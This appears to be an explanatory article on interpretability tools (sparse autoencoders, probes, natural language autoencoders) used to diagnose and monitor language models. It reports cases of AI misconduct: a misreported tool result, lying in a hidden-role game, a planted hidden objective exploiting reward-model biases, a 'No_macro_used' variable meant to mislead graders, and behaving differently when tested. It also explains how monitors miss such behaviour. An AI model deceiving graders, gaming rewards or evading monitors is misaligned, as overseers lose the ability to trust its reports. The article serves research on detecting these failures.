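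They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average, but the results were too noisy to verify any single claim. These checks all concern the input text, which anyone can read. A claim that the model believes the user is Russian is much harder to verify.

By these standards, the Russian reading is fairly credible, because it was a theme and persisted over many tokens. But the verbalizer is itself a language model and may infer things the activation doesn't contain. If its copy of Claude had learned from the same faulty pairs, it might have guessed "Russian" from the same faint clues. A Russian SAE feature or probe would be a useful second check, since a simple linear measurement has much less capacity to make such a guess.

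Some evidence suggests that the descriptions capture information the model uses. For the couplet about the carrot, the researchers edited an NLA's description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting related words to match, then converted the original and edited descriptions to vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to Opus 4.6's activations at the line break changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

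### When the signal becomes a training target

If the faulty training pairs were removed, the NLA could still be used as an independent check on whether the problem was gone. The Alibaba method instead trains the model on the warning signal itself, so after this training, low activation of a Chinese feature is weaker evidence that the model won't switch to Chinese than it was before. The script counts do show that switching fell.

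The penalty shrinks if the model becomes less inclined to write Chinese. It also shrinks if the model represents that inclination in other directions, or if the features' values decrease on all text. The penalty covers only four features in two layers, so many other directions are available. Even if neither of these changes happens, the switches most likely to remain after training are those that the penalized features never tracked.

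Suppose that 1% of answers switch language, both before and after training. If the untrained model's feature is high ahead of 90% of switches and in 5% of other answers, a low reading reduces the probability of a switch to about 0.1%. If, after training, the feature is high ahead of only 20% of switches and in 1% of other answers, a low reading reduces the probability only to 0.8%, which provides almost no reassurance.

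The remaining switches could show how much the signal has deteriorated. In the larger test, Qwen3-8B still switched to Chinese in about 180 answers (0.66%) after training with the penalty. If the Chinese feature no longer rises before those switches, it has stopped being useful as a warning. An investigator could also measure neurons, earlier layers or a new probe, as long as the penalty didn't include them. A new SAE would help too, because the old one learned its features from the model before that training.

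When a model wrongly switches to Chinese, Russian or Korean, counting characters will reveal failures that the features miss. Spanish words in a French answer are harder to count, and many other failures can't be measured with a simple count. Training against an internal signal is riskier in those cases, because the investigator may have no other reliable way to tell that the problem remains.

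## Refusals, invented facts and misreported results

Diagnosis is harder when a model's internal activity seems to contradict its answer than when the two agree, as when a Chinese feature rises before a Chinese word. Transluce demonstrated Monitor on such a case. Asked about Nicholas Carlini, a well-known computer security researcher, Llama responded that it didn't know who he was, even though its neurons for computer security were active. When Transluce turned off neurons associated with not knowing, the model produced facts about him.

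The model did not necessarily know these facts and withhold them. Asking it to guess also brings out facts about Carlini, so an ordinary prompt could reach them too. The security neurons are weak evidence that the model knows about him in particular. If a name appeared in training mostly near words like "attack" and "vulnerability", the model can associate it with security even if it has stored nothing else about the person. From the field alone, a model could say that Carlini is a researcher who has published on software flaws and works for a large technology company, and much of that would be right.

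An investigator can separate stored facts from good guesses by asking about many people in the same field. Suppose the investigator turns off the "don't know" neurons and asks for the employers of 100 little-known security researchers. The model names an employer for 80 of them, and 30 are right. The investigator then compares each answer with the employer of a different researcher on the list. If 25 of the answers also match there, stored facts about individuals account for only about five of the original 30. Also asking about invented people would show whether turning off the neurons brings out knowledge or just removes something that stops the model from making things up.

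### How models recognize names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for SAE features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They tested Gemma 2 models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature, they subtracted its firing frequency on the last token of unknown names from its firing frequency on the last token of known names.

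They wanted features that worked for every type of name, so they found each feature's smallest gap across the four types and chose the feature with the largest one. Reversing the subtraction gave the best feature for unknown names. In Gemma 2 2B, that feature was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name features were also active more often on 283 song titles released after the models' knowledge cutoff. This is a useful check because it doesn't depend on which questions the models got wrong.

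The features came from SAEs trained on the base model, before chatbot training, but they also affected the chatbot's refusals. On 100 questions about unknown names, raising the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every time. Raising the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often, and in one example it invented an answer about Wilson Brown instead of declining. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

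These changes were about twice the length of the residual stream vector. Ferrando and colleagues ran a different test that is more informative about how the model normally works. They edited the weights so that no part of the model could write to the unknown-name direction, and the model refused much less often.

They also found that the unknown-name feature affects whether the model looks up facts. Some attention heads copy facts about a subject from its name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even for known names. If the neurons in the Carlini example work the same way, they may have prevented the model from retrieving the facts, rather than making it withhold facts it had already retrieved. Turning the neurons off would lead the model to state the facts in either case.

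### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

The Anthropic researchers who found Claude 3.5 Haiku planning its rhymes also traced what determines whether it answers a question. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responded that it couldn't find a record of him. The chat format activated a group of "can't answer" features, so declining seems to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names activated this group further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the group, and the model answered "Basketball".

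Raising the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Lowering them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". Raising the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The interventions that succeeded were strong compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

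This mechanism can fail if the name is familiar but the model doesn't have the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active. Lowering their activity made the "can't answer" features much more active and eventually made the model decline. The known-answer features were inactive for Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, and the model declined without any intervention.

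| | The model has the fact | The model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the name as familiar | Correct answer (Jordan) | Invented answer (Karpathy) |
| Treats the name as unfamiliar | Unnecessary refusal (possibly Carlini) | Appropriate refusal (Batkin) |

We can't tell whether a refusal was unnecessary from the output alone, or from an intervention that simply makes the model answer. Turning off "don't know" neurons for Carlini resembles raising the known-answer features for Batkin, which produced only invented facts. The facts about Carlini are evidence of knowledge because they were correct, so the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they would have been to guess.

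How often a model invents an answer also varies with the type of question. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four models about invented subjects in 15 relations, so the right response was always to decline. A relation is highly linear if, for most subjects, a single linear map (a matrix plus an offset) converts the model's representation of the subject into its representation of the answer. The models invented answers more often for the more linear relations, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. One possible reason is that such a map produces an answer for any subject, even an invented one, while other relations require information stored about the particular subject. Investigators should therefore compare refusals and invented answers on the same type of question.

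A model may process a name as familiar even when it can't produce the requested fact, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs of uncertainty just before the answer. In an earlier Gemma chat model, they found a feature that was active on text about undisclosed or unexplained matters, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. It distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time. That is better than the 50% expected by chance, but not enough to judge a single answer.

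### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, started from the errors instead of the names. They sampled ten answers to each of many questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly without declining. GPT-4o marked the tokens that stated the answer. For each neuron, they measured its share of what its MLP block added to the residual stream:

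contribution = ‖a × d‖ / ‖MLP output‖

Here a is the neuron's activation and d is its down vector. Gao and colleagues averaged this quantity over the answer tokens, and separately over the other tokens, and trained a logistic regression to pick out the answer tokens of wrong answers. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values pushed most of them to zero. The neurons with positive weights, called H-Neurons, made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of each model's neurons. Llama-3.1-8B had roughly nine.

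They then tested the classifiers on new questions, with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, and compared them with classifiers trained on the same number of random neurons. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the result for random neurons in parentheses:

| Model | General knowledge | Biomedicine | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
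| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The classifiers worked on biomedical questions without any biomedical training, which suggests that they had learned more than patterns specific to TriviaQA. On questions about invented things, the neurons selected in Llama-3.1-8B did worse than random neurons and worse than chance, although Gao and colleagues say that the selected neurons beat random ones in every setting.

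The only honest response to a question about a medicine that doesn't exist is to decline or challenge the question. A classifier can therefore score very high on invented things by detecting whether the model is giving an answer at all, even if the neurons don't detect falsehood. This may be why even random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral-7B.

The training data are also confounded because the right and wrong answers came from different questions, and the questions a model always gets wrong probably involve more obscure subjects. Some of the selected neurons may therefore respond to rare names rather than to errors. Questions the model only sometimes answers correctly would be a better test, because the right and wrong answers would share the same subject, but Gao and colleagues excluded them to get a clearer signal.

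### Falsehood or willingness to comply

Gao and colleagues don't think that the neurons represent falsehood. They propose that the neurons represent over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even at the expense of truth or safety. To test this, they multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often each model:

- accepted a false premise, such as that cats have feathers
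- followed false information in the prompt
- abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it
- complied with a harmful request

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor, though not always steadily. Raising the factor by 1 increased compliance by an average of about 3 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. A rise across four very different tests is some evidence for a general tendency to comply. But the second test told the model to answer from the text provided, so following that text was arguably correct. The main results also include no comparison with the effects of scaling random neurons.

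Two follow-ups in 2026 measured accuracy instead of compliance. One of them, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, April 2026), selected neurons separately for general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and code in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and only 0.563 in the others. In three of the models, multiplying the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 changed the rate of wrong answers by less than one percentage point, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

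Their results don't rule out over-compliance, because most of their tasks asked the model to choose from a few given answers and left little room for declining. The choice of tasks may also explain some of the poor transfer. In the finance task, the model had to classify the sentiment of a sentence, and a mistake there isn't an invented fact. On tasks with two possible answers, a classifier can do well just by detecting which answer the model gave, if one of them is wrong more often. Which answer is wrong more often could easily reverse on another task. In one model, a classifier trained on the task of finding flaws in code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgments, which means it usually ranked right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

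In September, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, using only factual questions. Classifiers trained on one set of questions did better than chance on the others. The one trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions, higher than its 0.811 on TriviaQA itself. Together with the results from April, this suggests the signal carries over between kinds of factual question but not to every kind of mistake.

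Turning off nine hallucination neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%, although accuracy should have risen if these neurons caused wrong answers. Changing random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may not be specific to the hallucination neurons. Cavus and colleagues interpret the drop as support for a causal role because it was statistically significant. But they counted refusals as wrong answers, so accuracy would also fall if the model declined more often, as the over-compliance hypothesis predicts. Counting correct, incorrect and declined answers separately would show whether the model gave more wrong answers or declined more often.

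Cavus and colleagues also found that, across the three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 selections had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method had not selected. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and small changes in the data can alter which one it keeps. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets of neurons that overlapped by only 0.45 to 0.69. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

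High activity in these neurons is a reason to check an answer for invented facts, but it doesn't explain why the model invented them. The neurons may be responding to an obscure subject or to the model's tendency to answer, and using slightly different training questions might have identified other neurons.

### A tool returned 492 and Claude reported 491

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reported a different result from the one its tool had returned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a case in which a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to its instructions, tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, but it had to report results accurately.

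The researchers read the model's activations with a natural language autoencoder, the tool that had described the Russian replies. At the token where Claude misreported the tool's result, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect. Together with the hidden tool output and the unmentioned discrepancy, these descriptions could easily have supported the interpretation that Claude decided to lie about what the tool had returned.

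The references to deception were absent from the tokens before the answer, so they came too late to influence the choice of 491. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret them as a sign that the model had detected the mismatch, not that it was planning to deceive.

The earlier descriptions suggested a simpler cause, that Claude had worked out 491 while reading the question and later used that answer instead of the tool's. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which extends attribution to the effects of features on one another. Features for "ends in 91" were active on the original problem, before the tool ran, and an "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's output. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to both results, but more strongly to its own.

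This is good evidence about where 491 came from, because two different methods agree and the "ends in 91" features were active before there was any tool result to misreport. It explains less about why Claude didn't mention that the tool had returned something else, because the activity on the answer token could still have influenced the rest of the reply. The absence of earlier references to deception is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the descriptions cover only one layer and can leave things out.

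Further experiments would test the explanation directly. Suppressing the "ends in 91" features on the question should make Claude more likely to report 492. On a calculation too hard to do without the tool, Claude should report whatever the tool returns, since it has no answer of its own. To investigate why Claude didn't mention the discrepancy, the researchers could tell it that the user can see the tool's output. If Claude then points out the discrepancy, its earlier silence depended on the output being hidden. If it still doesn't, concealment becomes a less likely explanation.

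## Watching concept neurons continuously: false alarms and misses

Every case so far began after someone noticed a strange output. A monitor instead reads the activations in every conversation and flags the conversations that deserve attention. Its designer has to choose which neurons or features to read, what threshold each must exceed to count as active, how to combine readings from many tokens into one decision, and how to respond to an alarm. The response might be to block the reply, send the conversation to a reviewer or just keep a record.

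An investigator diagnosing one prompt can check a chance cluster of active neurons and dismiss it. Error rates matter much more for a monitor, because it covers millions of prompts, too many for people to check this way.

### A toxicity detector made of a few features

*Qwen-Scope* describes a simple monitor that detects toxic messages without any training beyond that of the SAE. The Qwen team used messages in 13 languages, about 5,000 in each, half of them toxic. In each language, they chose features on 4,000 messages and tested them on the other 1,000. They ranked the features in each layer by the gap in firing frequency between toxic and clean messages, and kept the top one to ten. The detector flags a message if any of these features activates above zero on any token.

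They scored the detector with F1, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are right) and recall R (the share of toxic messages that the detector catches):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

In English, the detector's F1 was above 0.90 at the best layer of both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Adding features beyond the first few helped little. The layer with the largest single gap was usually the best one or close to it, so the result doesn't depend much on choosing the layer after seeing the test scores. With only a tenth of the messages for choosing features, the detector kept about 99% of its performance across the languages.

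Features chosen in English still worked well in Russian and French, but much worse in Arabic and Chinese, and especially in Amharic. They probably respond partly to toxicity in general and partly to the vocabulary of related languages. Features transferred better in the larger model, and combining the best features from several layers helped most in the languages where a single layer did poorly.

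The any-feature rule makes each alarm easy to trace to a feature and a token, but it is likely to raise false alarms on long messages. Suppose ten features each fire by mistake on one token in 10,000, independently of one another. A clean 100-token message gives them 1,000 chances to misfire, so the probability of a false alarm is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10%. For a clean 2,000-token message, it is 86%. A higher threshold or averaging over tokens would reduce these false alarms, but either could miss harm confined to one short phrase.

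### When harm is rare

Half of the messages in the Qwen team's test were toxic, which is very unlike the traffic of most chatbots. Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. On balanced data, 90% of its alarms are right and its F1 is 0.90. If only one message in 1,000 is harmful, a million messages give these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
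| Messages | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Alarms | 900 | 99,900 |

Only 900 of the 100,800 alarms (0.9%) are correct, and F1 falls to 0.02. The detector is the same as before, and only the mix of messages has changed.

For half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. A test with 500 clean messages is far too small to confirm such a rate, because even a detector that flagged none of them could have an actual false-alarm rate of up to 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

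Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) measures this trade-off for a lie detector based on SAE features. The detector is a logistic regression on the maximum, minimum and average activation over a response of each of 1,598 features, selected because their labels matched keywords such as "lie" and "deceit". With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of honest responses, it caught most of the lies. To catch more than 99% of the lies, it had to flag more than 10% of honest responses. If one response in 1,000 were a lie, about a third or more of the alarms would be correct at the first threshold, compared with about 1% at the second.

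The better setting depends on what happens after an alarm. Blocking a reply by mistake leaves a user without an answer, while a second check only takes some computation. Suppose a slower check examines every message that the 90% detector flags, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. It would leave 810 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms would be correct. This assumes that the detector and the slower check make independent errors, which is optimistic because a nurse's question about poisons could wrongly trigger both. If the alarms are also used to train the model, it may learn to avoid triggering them without giving up the behavior.

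### Features that miss their own concept

Someone who receives a false alarm can recognize it as false, but a miss leaves no record. A monitor can miss harmful messages even if the feature it tracks is labeled correctly.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to represent words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short". Instead, a feature for the word "short" was active, and it also supplied the information that the word starts with S. When they removed the starts-with-S part of this second feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

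They call this absorption, and it results from how an SAE is trained. Let s and t be directions of length 1, at right angles, for "starts with S" and "short". Two separate features would represent the word "short" with a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature that points along s + t gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, or about 1.4. Training penalizes total strength, so it favors the single feature and leaves the general "starts with S" feature inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features.

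*SAEBench* (2025) explains that absorption can affect any pair of concepts in which one implies the other, as "pig" implies "mammal". A feature for harmful requests could therefore be inactive on requests for ransomware if the SAE also has a ransomware feature. Reading the passages that activate the general feature wouldn't reveal this gap, because the ransomware requests would not be among them.

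*Matryoshka* SAEs reduce absorption by making small groups of features reconstruct the activations on their own. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one in which the first 2,048 features must do this, as must the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The early features have to cover general concepts completely because later ones can't fill the gaps. With 40 active features per token, the absorption rate on first letters was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a common alternative. The alternative also spread each letter over three features on average, so a monitor that read only one of them would miss cases that the other two covered. The Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction explained slightly less of the variance, 70% instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. First letters are unusually easy to check, though, and it is unclear how much the method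 would help with a concept such as harmful intent.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without relying on their labels. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write ten more like them, and measured how many of the new passages also activated the feature. Of the 1,347 features with clear meanings that they found in a million-feature SAE, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Bad imitations don't explain the failures, because people who did not know where the passages came from judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

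Most of the features did well, but about 6% had large gaps. The true share with large gaps could be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that became inactive in shortened passages, which together made up about 79% of their original sample. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider, so an SAE with more specific features may be worse for monitoring.

A change of language can cause misses even for a simple concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a Gemma-2-9B feature for mentions of living rooms. It distinguished English sentences with the phrase "living room" from those without it almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). On French translations of the sentences, the AUROC was 0.64, and the feature never activated on the French phrase.

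### Concepts with no feature

Some concepts may have no SAE feature, even when the SAE reconstructs activations well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trains SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Three of four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such a gap in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted hidden objective. Its training data included a fictional study of biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the Haiku model to exploit these supposed biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An SAE trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but apparently none for exploiting reward models. A monitor built on this SAE could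 have detected the chocolate without showing why it mattered.

### Talk about deception

A feature can have an accurate label, respond to every passage on its topic and still be useless as a monitor. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models in a hidden-role game in which the model secretly leads one side. The other players ask which side it is on, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models lied at least once.

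In Gemma 2, features labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the model's lies. Only a feature for secrecy was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, steering more than 100 features with labels related to deception did not stop the model from lying, although the same tool could stop it from mentioning bananas.

This is probably because labels describe the text that activates a feature most. For a deception feature, that might be a novel about a traitor or a news report about fraud. A model that lies about its role writes something like "I am a Liberal", which isn't about deception. A monitor based on these features would raise alarms about the novel and miss the lie.

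These results are preliminary. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran 2 to 30 trials per model, and lying in a game that rewards it may differ internally from other lying. They also report that unlabeled features could separate responses that went along with insider trading from refusals. But the features that differed most included ones for securities regulation, financial transactions and code that executes trades. These might be just as active on a legal trade, so the comparison needed to include responses in which the model traded legally.

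The 1,598 deception features in the lie detector did much better because a logistic regression had learned from known lies how to weight them. The features' labels only narrowed down the candidates. Some of the useful features may have responded to properties of those lies that have little to do with deception.

### Trained probes

An investigator with labeled examples can skip the features and train a probe directly on the model's activations. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well the two approaches detect harmful intent in users' messages. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised by jailbreaks, and tested them on different prompts with new jailbreaks. The test also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as asking for synonyms of its key words.

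A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE feature fit the training data well, which suggests that the SAE represents harmful intent across many features. Combinations of about 20 features fit the training data, but they transferred less well to the new prompts than the probe did. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a detector with few inputs has fewer ways to pick up irrelevant patterns. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

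The SAE caused part of the problem by discarding relevant information. A probe on its reconstructions scored about 0.05 lower on the new prompts than a probe on the original activations. After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the DeepMind team made research on SAEs a lower priority.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 113 datasets, ranging from grammar to front-page headlines. They chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data and then measured its score on test data, because choosing on the test data would have favored whichever approach had more variants. They did this with and without feature-based detectors among the options, and including those detectors slightly lowered the average test score. The detectors also didn't help on average when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or examples were mislabeled, the conditions in which features seemed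 most likely to have an advantage.

An earlier study by Anthropic found a small advantage for features in detecting biological misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that this may have depended on the dataset or on a weak baseline. In their tests, features outperformed probes on 19.6% of datasets when the features could use every token and the probes could use only the last. After the researchers added a probe that learned which tokens to use, the share fell to 8.7%.

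A feature did outperform a probe in one comparison. In a standard collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, about a quarter of the labels disagreed with the majority vote of three language models. On those sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the language models more often than a probe trained on the faulty labels. The SAE had learned the feature without labels, so labeling errors could not affect it.

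More recent work on deception has found features to be about as good as raw activations, but no better. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, reached this result in Gemma-2-27B. They also found that training data mattered a great deal. The table shows AUROCs for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on four kinds of lie, first for a probe trained on other examples of deception and then for one trained on half of the same test set:

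| Lie | Trained on other examples | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Misstating what the model is, such as claiming to be human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

On the last two kinds of lie, the probe trained on other examples usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The high scores in the last column show that the activations did contain the relevant information, although those probes had the extra advantage of reading the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. Classifiers based on hallucination-associated neurons also transferred poorly to some new tasks.

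*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning (2026)* reports that its detectors, which were also probes, separated lies requested by the prompt from truthful responses with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00. For lies that Llama models told without being instructed to, the AUROCs were between 0.53 and 0.72. This gap is especially important for monitoring because a monitor in real use is mostly meant to catch lies that nobody requested. An overall score would have hidden the gap, since fewer than one in ten of the lies were spontaneous.

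### When nobody knows what to look for

An SAE learns its features without being given a list of concepts, so they can reveal a problem that nobody suspects, whereas a probe needs examples of what it is supposed to detect. When Smith and colleagues looked for the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one of the best was a question-mark feature. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. They corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing the two methods, so features had contributed to the probe's excellent score.

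Ordinary probes can also find such flaws. In a dataset of text by people and by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one of the best features responded to periods, because the AI-written texts were more likely to end with a period. They then reached the same conclusion without features, by running an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and reading the passages where its output was highest. But an SAE can separate several properties that distinguish the same two groups, whereas a probe finds only one direction.

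Other unsupervised tools may be more useful than features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents various tools and asked them to find the cause of the planted misbehavior in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data, because its descriptions linked the chocolate and other oddities to reward-model biases. SAE features did not reliably help. The autoencoder had an advantage because it started as a copy of the investigated model, so it already contained what that model had learned about the fictional study.

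An unsupervised tool can therefore suggest what to look for, and the investigator can then collect examples and train a probe to monitor it.

### Evaluation awareness

A classifier could also detect toxic messages by reading the text instead of the activations. *Qwen-Scope* does not compare its detector with such a classifier, so its high F1 score shows that features can detect toxicity but not that they are needed for it. Activations are more useful when the text doesn't reveal the problem, as with evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested. If it behaves well for that reason, the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

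Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 did not state in its responses. They sampled 50 random tokens from each response, used the natural language autoencoder to describe the activations at each one, and had another model grade whether each description referred to a test. If at least one did, they counted the response as showing evaluation awareness. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grading model agreed with them on 97%.

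Nobody can observe directly whether Claude believed it was in a test. The researchers instead changed conditions that should make this belief more or less likely, and checked whether the readings changed in the same direction:

1. **Tests and real use.** More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, none of the responses mentioned the suspicion in writing. In ordinary coding sessions, only 2 of 50 did, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
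2. **Steering.** The researchers subtracted the activations on a control prompt from those on a prompt that said the model was being tested, then added the difference during six evaluations. The readings rose on all six, and fell when the researchers subtracted the difference instead.
3. **Realistic wording.** They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. A chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The readings fell or stayed the same on all 11, though some of the differences were within the noise.

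Each comparison has a different weakness. Tests differ from real conversations in subject and format, so the descriptions might reflect those differences. Steering puts a signal about testing into the activations, so finding it there afterward doesn't show that the model forms a belief about being tested without steering. The rewritten prompts are the closest match because they keep the task the same, but rewriting also removes exam formatting that a description might mention. Together, the three results are good evidence that the readings track something related to the model's belief.

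They don't show what a particular reading means. If the grading model wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, then with 50 descriptions per response, about 5% of responses would count as aware by mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions. An investigator could test a feature or probe for evaluation awareness in the same three ways.

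Reading the output worked better on one evaluation, a scenario that gave Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. Claude wrote about the suspicion in more responses than the autoencoder flagged. The 50 tokens were a small sample of responses that ran to thousands of tokens, and the descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even next to where Claude had written it.

One could also ask the model afterward whether it was in a test, but the question might prompt it to connect clues that it had not connected during its original response, and it might not answer honestly.

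### Audits before release

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe how Anthropic used internal readings in two audits before releasing models in 2026. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders helped investigate the replies in the wrong language and the misreported tool result. On nine alignment evaluations, the auditors also used steering to suppress the model's representation of being tested. On the three where awareness of being tested was noticeable before steering, both the model's written mentions of it and the autoencoder's readings of it fell as the steering became stronger.

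Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of that model, describes a training task that prohibited macros. The model wrote a script that used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Anyone who read the script closely could see that this was false. The autoencoder's output suggested that the variable was meant to mislead whoever graded the task. None of this appeared in the model's written reasoning.

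Such a description could be made up, so the researchers tested a similar one in Opus 4.6. They asked Claude for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, converted the edit into a change in activations and applied it at a single token of the prompt. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change.
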